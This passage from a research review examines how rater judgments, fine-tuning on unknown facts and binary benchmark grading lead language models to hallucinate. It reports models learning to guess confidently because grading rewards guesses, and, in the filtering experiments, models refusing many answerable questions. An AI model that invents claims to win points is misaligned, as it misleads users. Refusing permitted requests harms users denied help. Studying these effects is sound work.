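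In none of these studies do raters learn of the errors in a long answer and then choose between it and a shorter one. A direct test would give half of the raters a list of each answer's errors before they choose. If 70% of the uninformed raters and 50% of the informed ones chose the longer answer, the 20-point difference would be due to raters failing to catch errors. The informed raters who still chose the longer answer would prefer it despite knowing its errors.

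Until someone runs such a test, FLAME's counts offer a rough guide. In biographies, the model added 8.2 false claims for every 3.5 true ones. A fully informed rater would approve of that trade only if a false claim did less than half as much harm as a true one did good, and few readers would weigh them that way. For FAVA, the model added almost seven true claims for each false one, a trade many readers would accept.

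The grader scored answers to thousands of varied prompts, though, and extra detail probably improved many of them. Even if no biography was misjudged, the model could have learned from those prompts to give fuller answers in general, including about people it knew little about. Careful raters who rightly preferred detail in the answers they saw could thus have taught the model to invent it elsewhere.

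## Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

A model can learn to hallucinate from training examples that contain no mistakes, even when no rater has misjudged anything. OpenAI described this problem with supervised fine-tuning when it launched ChatGPT. For example, a contractor may correctly write down a birthday that the model never learned in pretraining. The model may memorise that date, but all it can learn about answering birthday questions for other people is to give a date.

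Well-informed contractors write more answers that go beyond what the model has learned. If training on such answers causes much hallucination, giving contractors better research tools could make hallucination worse, even though well-informed raters catch more of the model's errors.

### Where the idea came from

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, cite a 2021 post by the AI researcher Leo Gao, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, as an early source of the idea. Behavior cloning means training a model to copy demonstrations. Gao's argument concerns information, $h$, that affects the person's answer but that the model lacks. The best imitation the model can learn is then

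$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the model's estimate of how likely each possibility is, and $P(x \mid h)$ is how a person who knew $h$ would answer. Writing an answer from this distribution amounts to picking one possibility at random and then writing as if it were known to be true. A model that gives 7 March a one-in-365 chance will state 7 March about once in 365 attempts, as flatly as the contractor stated the real date.

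Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model was still well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning. This is compatible with Gao's argument, because they measured how much a model's answers varied over 50 attempts, while Gao's argument is about how sure each answer sounds. A model that gives 50 different birthdays in 50 attempts can be well calibrated by their measure and still sound certain every time.

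In his 2023 talk at Berkeley, Schulman gave the example of training a model to name the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the title, *Solo*, was missing from the pretraining text, training on the correct answer teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the information. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that the people who write the training examples usually can't tell what the model has learned. He also predicted that a small model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has more knowledge than the small model.

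Schulman proposed that developers first add examples in which the model expresses uncertainty, questions a false premise or admits a mistake. These examples teach the model the wording but not when to use it, so the second step was reinforcement learning, which he thought could teach that. One obstacle was that OpenAI's reward model learned from rankings, which gave no useful signal of how much better one answer was than another.

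Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and suggested scoring correct answers high, abstentions medium-low and wrong answers strongly negative. Goldberg also noted two ways this could fail. If a model never says "I don't know", the reward cannot reinforce that response, so the model first needs some supervised examples of it. Once the model learns the response, it may use it too often.

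A reader objected in the comments that, in OpenAI's results, InstructGPT hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. But that result came from closed-domain tasks, and Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning, are at least compatible with Goldberg's argument.

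### Measuring what a model knows

To test the idea, researchers first have to find out which facts a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions based on Wikidata, an online database of facts. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each with four examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 was right, which was true of 36% of the facts. For example, when asked where Benedict is, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, the correct answer.

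They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts. All the training answers were correct, and none of the test questions appeared in training. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Training without the unknown examples made little difference to accuracy at that point.

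The harm came with longer training. Let $k$ be the known examples that the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and $u$ the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. Since the model always gave an answer, lower accuracy meant more false answers. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar formula held for types of question that were not in the training data, so learning where an unfamiliar town is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

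The table shows test accuracy for models trained on a single category of facts, at the peak and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | All test questions | Test questions the model had always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Only random samples sometimes right | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
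| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The last row shows that after learning only unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a training set where half the facts were unknown. At its peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. For every 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 and 57 when the training set kept the real answers. So the change removed about 35 wrong answers, but also about 7 correct ones. It also prevented the decline with longer training, and accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

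Developers can estimate what a model knows fairly well by questioning it repeatedly. This weakens Goldberg's claim that only reinforcement learning can solve the problem, because Goldberg assumed that developers cannot know what a model knows. But the estimate takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their questions, which is why they tested only one model.

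### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues proposed that when a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it falls back on a blind guess learned from the unfamiliar questions in its training data. The model can't work out the right answers to those questions during training, but it can reduce its error by learning what their answers tend to look like.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's choices approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached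 half B and half C. The models differed only in their unfamiliar training examples, so those examples must have determined how they guessed.

The researchers compared three training sets of trivia questions. A model trained on all the real answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" increasingly abstained instead. The third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but these were attached to randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Expressions of doubt in the training data therefore need to be paired with the questions the model cannot answer.

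The same paper contains a small test of Schulman's remedy. The researchers gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and varied the score for abstaining. When abstaining also scored −3, a blind guess among four options was better, averaging −1.75 points, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, answering had a higher expected score only if the model was more than 60% sure, and the model learned to abstain. These were short questions with answer keys, and the results for longer answers depend on what supplies the reward.

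### What the reward model does not know

Kang and colleagues' trivia experiments showed that reward models also score unfamiliar claims unreliably. Their scores may be wrong even if every human judgment in their training data was right.

Suppose that raters check every claim perfectly, and that 90% of the claims the reward model can't recognise are true, because a knowledgeable system wrote the answers. If a true claim earns 2 points and a false one earns −3, the reward model's best estimate for any unrecognised claim is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$. The chat model then starts inventing claims of the same kind, of which only 20% are true. These should score −2 on average but receive 1.5. The verification failure is inside the reward model, so more careful raters would not prevent it.

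Kang and colleagues found this pattern in longer answers. They trained two reward models on top of Llama 2, both with labels from an automatic checker. The first learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which had often learned facts that Llama 2 had not, and it greatly overestimated the scores of answers on unfamiliar subjects. The second learned from Llama 2's own answers. These were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. The table shows the average share of true claims in a chat model's answers after training with each reward model.

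| Training | Biographies | Plots of films and books |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

Changing whose answers the reward model learned from mattered more than adding reinforcement learning. The model in the last row made about as many true claims as the one above it but far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television series, the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog and an owner called Jimmy. The model in the last row said only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets.

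OpenAI's original procedure probably avoided some of this problem, because its raters ranked messages that the chatbot itself had written. A reward model trained on public votes about other companies' models is at greater risk. But learning from the model's own answers helps only if the labels are accurate. If raters approve claims the model invented, the reward model will again learn to give unfamiliar claims high scores. Raters therefore need to check facts well, although that alone is not enough.

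### Learning to guess, or forgetting

The errors that Gekhman and colleagues found look more like forgetting, though they thought the model was learning to give answers that its knowledge did not support. A model that has learned to guess should do so on questions it can't answer, but theirs also failed on questions it had always answered correctly.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the main example, accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the fine-tuning data contained only known facts.

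To find the cause of the damage, the researchers taught the model which countries thousands of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million invented places, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and random codes by no more than 4. If the damage came from learning to guess, both kinds of name should have caused it. In a test with 10,000 places, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real cities. Apparently, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there.

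Kaplan and colleagues addressed the cause by penalizing the model for drifting from the answers it gave early in fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points with the penalty.

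*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu et al., 2025) also found that training a model on new facts makes it less accurate on facts it already knows. The researchers invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, taught some of them to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and then fine-tuned it on others it had not seen. After three passes, a typical amount of training, accuracy on known facts of the same type had fallen by more than half. Accuracy fell most when every example of a type was unknown, even if there were few of them. A small batch of examples about a wholly new subject may therefore do more harm than the same number of unfamiliar facts scattered among familiar ones. After fine-tuning, the model attended less to the person's name and more to the wording around it, and training on a few known facts at the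 end largely reversed this. The researchers also ran key experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Forgetting explains the drop in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found better than learned guessing does. It doesn't explain Kang and colleagues' results, where the training answers to unfamiliar questions determined whether the model guessed or abstained. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment could not show whether the model had also learned to guess about places it never knew, because it counted only errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, and every training example had an answer.

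An experiment on ordinary chat data suggests that models do learn to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They kept these numbers fixed and changed only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model knew. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | People the model declined to describe | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
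|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. The other two were also trained on many answers containing facts they did not know, which probably taught them to answer anyway. Forgetting alone would not predict such a sharp change in refusal rates. Raising the share of unknown claims from zero to half produced nearly all of the effect.

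### Removing unknown answers from the data

If fine-tuning on unknown facts were the main cause of hallucination, removing those facts should remove most of it. Becker and colleagues tried this on 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection of answers written by volunteers. Before fine-tuning Qwen3, they had it answer five questions about each factual claim, twice each. Another model wrote the questions. A claim counted as known if Qwen3 gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About a fifth of the claims failed this test. The model that wrote the questions then rewrote the volunteers' answers without those claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

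The researchers compared this with a simpler filter that removes claims the model gives a low probability. The table shows the results for the 500 biographies, with the counts of unsupported claims calculated from the published percentages.

| Training data | People declined | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
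| Claims the model could not recall removed, some refusals added | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

The simpler filter gives the clearest estimate of how much unknown facts contribute to unsupported claims, because it hardly changed how often the model declined to answer. It reduced unsupported claims by about a third without reducing the number of correct ones. On a broader set of subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, it reduced unsupported claims by about a quarter. Most of the errors remained, though a better filter might remove more.

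The stricter method removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims in biographies, mainly by teaching the model to decline about half of the requests. In the biographies the model did write, 44% of the claims were still unsupported. The method also made the model refuse too often. In one test, half of the questions contained an invented term and the other half had answers. The published figures imply that the model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions but also 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 51% and 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also refused some requests for creative writing.

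These models are small, and an automatic checker judged the claims. Developers of larger models have also adopted the idea. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta matched Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Such filtering can prevent fine-tuning from adding errors, but it does not remove the errors a pretrained model already makes.

Later stages of training can also teach a model to decline, as Schulman expected. Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. It declined 9 of the 500 requests for biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on ranked pairs of answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46% and then to 52%. On the broader set of subjects, where it declined no more than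 29 of 500 requests, the share rose only from 77.9% to 78.5%.

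## Grading that rewards guessing over "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but most tests don't reward declining. They use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists through the later stages of training because developers choose between models and training methods using scores that reward guessing.

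### Why a guess never scores worse

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing on 1,000 such questions earns about 3 points and produces about 997 false statements, while answering "I don't know" every time earns no points.

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, however unsure the model is. If a question has a right answer and a finite number of possible answers, at least one of them must have some chance of being right. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores 0. If no answer would be marked right, guessing also scores 0.

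In the earlier model of when guessing pays, binary grading with a perfect grader is the case where $d=1$ and $L=0$, in which the model should always answer. If the grader stays perfect and errors carry a penalty, the condition for answering becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{1+L} = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. This is equivalent to a penalty of 3, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3.

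Examiners have long used such penalties when testing people. Kalai and colleagues mention several national entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, SWE-bench (which tests whether models can fix real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions).

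The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6. AI graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which rewards guessing even more.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that metric does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error.

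The survey is good evidence that the best-known benchmarks reward guessing, but these benchmarks mostly test reasoning, programming or following instructions. Guessing wrong on a multiple-choice physics question or submitting a faulty software fix is different from making up a fact, such as someone's birthday. The benchmarks would cause much hallucination only if the habit of guessing carried over to ordinary factual questions.

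### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to compare OpenAI's o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini. They tested the models first without mentioning any scoring rule and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
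| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.1 per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1, o4-mini would score about −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5, so both would score higher by never answering.

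GPT-5-mini also overtook o4-mini on accuracy once the researchers told it to guess. It attempted about 62 more of every 100 questions but got only about 6 more right. Most of its abstentions had therefore been on questions it could not answer, and abstaining had lowered its score under binary grading.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which tell the model how the test scores errors and abstentions. For example, a question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the note would be an instruction to make a best guess. Most benchmarks use closed rubrics, which leave the scoring rule unstated.

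A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing even if the model were not told about it, but developers would have to agree on its size. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. A model tuned to one hidden penalty may also do badly under another. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training, where a fixed penalty teaches a model a single confidence threshold. If the rubric states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

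To see how scoring might affect a developer's choices, the researchers tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
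|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

GPT-5's scores imply that the check cut its wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions. Many users would welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see it fall from 0.49 to 0.42 and might reject the check. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.50 to 0.51 with no penalty and from 0.18 to 0.30 with a penalty of 1. The other three models also improved under both stated rules.

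The gain with no penalty is less impressive than it looks because the researchers changed the procedure for that case. Abstaining can't raise the score when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The second column also shows that the check is worthwhile even when the model isn't told about the penalty. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score only from 0.28 to 0.30 with the check, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 without it.

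Even then, the models guessed too often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

In all but one of the comparisons in the *Nature* article, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Smaller models may react mostly to the wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt used the *Nature* article's wording to offer 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining.

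When abstaining earned 75% credit, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Increasing the credit from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A sentence that permitted abstaining but gave no threshold led to 55% abstention. The models apparently responded to being offered the option to abstain, and hardly at all to how much credit it earned.

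Moon showed each model one of its own answers with a stated probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The choice still barely depended on the threshold, which suggests that the models' not knowing how likely they were to be right does not fully explain the earlier result.

Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on thresholds of 50% and 90% to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in the training data, the model answered about 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it also stopped abstaining when the same line was added.

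These results may not apply to frontier models, which did respond to the threshold. But they mean that a higher abstention rate under an open rubric is weak evidence that a model adjusts its answers to the penalty for errors. Testers would also need to vary the penalty and check whether the answers change accordingly.

Developers can also state payoffs when using a finished model, without changing any benchmark, as *I-CALM* (2026) does. According to Moon, *I-CALM* found that models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

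### From test scores to trained models

One way binary grading could increase hallucination is through training. Developers may use a benchmark's questions and scoring directly as a training reward, and the model then learns to guess because a guess might be rewarded. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When developers train on it, any reply without the right number gets no reward, including an honest abstention.

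Alternatively, developers may keep the benchmark out of training but use its scores to decide which data, methods and models to adopt. Changing the benchmark's scoring would then affect training only through those decisions. Kalai and colleagues rely mainly on this indirect effect, and OpenAI's announcement of their work says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

The SimpleQA study makes the indirect route plausible because it identifies a method that removes most of GPT-5's errors but scores worse on accuracy. However, the researchers did not document a developer rejecting such a method. They also did not train models under the new scoring and count their false statements, so the study does not show that changing benchmarks lowers hallucination in deployed models.

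GPT-5-mini is evidence against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released it even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, at a time when nearly all the leading benchmarks used binary grading. Hallucination had also been falling for years under binary grading, so developers evidently care about more than accuracy scores.

Models also behave as if wrong answers carry some penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured when Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstains without being given a threshold. It tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. A model fully adapted to binary grading would never abstain, whereas a 39% threshold corresponds to an error penalty of about 0.6, which is still too low for medical or legal questions. It is therefore more defensible to claim that binary benchmarks slow the reduction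 of hallucination. This would explain why models abstain too little, but not why they hallucinate at all.

Reforming the benchmarks would also not change human raters' dislike of refusals, so a developer could penalize errors in every test and still train the model on ratings that reward guessing.

A better test of the causal claim would give two teams the same pretrained model and the same choice of post-training methods. One team would see accuracy scores, and the other would see scores that deduct points for wrong answers. Comparing the two finished models on ordinary user questions would show how much the choice of score matters.

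### Objections to the proposal

*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, The Algorithmic Bridge's review of the 2025 paper, objects that a model cannot abstain when it doesn't realise it is wrong. The example is a riddle about a surgeon who refuses to operate on a boy because "he is my son". In the familiar version, the father has died and the surgeon is the mother. If someone rewrites the riddle so that the mother has died, models may still give a surprising answer, although the surgeon is simply the father.

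The objection has merit because a penalty discourages only answers about which the model is uncertain. The negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that models are often overconfident or that they answer even when uncertain. Open rubrics can expose this problem, but they don't improve a model's ability to judge its own reliability. Kalai and colleagues dispute the related claim that only very capable models can avoid hallucinating. They point out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

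The same review asks why companies would adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' flaws. One reader called the paper a "giant cope" for blaming the tests instead of the technology. That is partly unfair, because half of the paper traces errors to pretraining. But three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which can already choose which scores to optimise.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) counted abstentions separately when testing models on descriptions of people, places and other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%, because Llama abstained more. Graded on accuracy alone, they would have tied. But error penalties could make models abstain too much. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which could frustrate users even if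 most of those abstentions were justified.

### Error penalties in 2026

The most prominent benchmark with an error penalty is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, equal to the credit for a correct one. The rubric is only partly open, because the prompt, as quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly but doesn't give the size of the penalty.

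Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at first, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it answered wrongly on 81% of the questions it did not get right, a share Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%.

Scores have since risen sharply. In October 2026, the company released a revised set of 3,000 questions that leaves out those most models now answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, so the penalty for wrong answers puts it ahead of Claude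 Fable 5.1.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking of overall ability. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted, which was penalties in the main scoreboards and not just in specialist tests. According to VentureBeat, the index gave accuracy and the hallucination rate 6.25% of the weight each in early 2026. By June, accuracy had 8% and avoiding hallucination 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis's current version gives them 10% and 5%.

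The shift towards accuracy makes guessing more attractive. For a model that gets half of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 20%, another guess would raise its index score under equal weights only if the model were more than 77% sure. Under the current weights, the threshold is about 56%. The index still discourages wild guesses on these questions, but pass-or-fail tests make up half of the index's total weight.

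Other evaluations use different penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products that search a company's documents before answering. It set a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but did not tell the products about it, in order to measure how often they abstain as sold. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs outside its index gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. This discourages a model from adding invented details to good work. However, failed work and an abstention both score zero, so a model with no other way to pass may still gain by guessing.

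AI companies have begun to report errors and abstentions too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives both for SimpleQA. According to the *Nature* article, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. These changes in reporting do not show whether the companies also changed how they choose training methods.

Results for Google's models suggest that developers may be responding. VentureBeat reported hallucination rates of 88% and 85% on AA-Omniscience for the two Gemini 3 models with the highest accuracy. On the revised questions, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model listed. The drop is so large that Google probably made a deliberate effort to get the model to abstain. It is harder to tell whether the benchmark prompted that effort, because customers also have reasons to want fewer false answers.

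## Training with answer keys

When developers train a model on questions with an answer key, an automated grader catches every wrong final answer. Human raters can miss errors because they run out of time or mistake confident prose for knowledge. If these limits caused most hallucination, training with a key should reduce it, at least on questions that have one. If hallucination stays the same or rises, it must have another cause.

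Developers have run this experiment on a large scale, though for other reasons. They used reinforcement learning on checkable answers to produce the reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

### Training that removes abstentions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, instructing them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

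All four models declined fewer of these questions after the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. In one test problem, someone writes down a run of consecutive whole numbers and erases one, and the solver has to work out which. The researchers removed the detail that the numbers start at 1, which left too little information to solve it. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

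The training did not penalize wrong answers more than abstentions, so the best strategy was always to answer, as in the earlier model of guessing.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" scored 1. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on school mathematics |
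|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30%, before it learned to decline. On 40 harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that drop. An AI model had rewritten the problems, and in a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of the rewrites were faulty, so training may have rewarded the models for declining some problems they could have solved.

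The second column is surprising because the training used only mathematics, while the test included questions such as where all aliens are located. However, the accuracy tests covered only mathematics and physics, so the models may also have started to decline factual questions they could answer. Guessing also carried no penalty when a question had an answer. The new problems taught the models to detect when a question lacks information, which is different from detecting that they never learned a fact, such as someone's birthday.

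### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared several reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, while the chat model DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% truthfully. On HaluEval, where a model has to pick the correct one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

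The other comparisons mostly involve small models trained to imitate R1's output, without reinforcement learning of their own. One of these scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%. Lost knowledge can't explain a score that low, so the model may often have failed to give a usable reply.

OpenAI reported a similar rise in its April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. One of the tests, PersonQA, consists of questions on publicly available facts about people.

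| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

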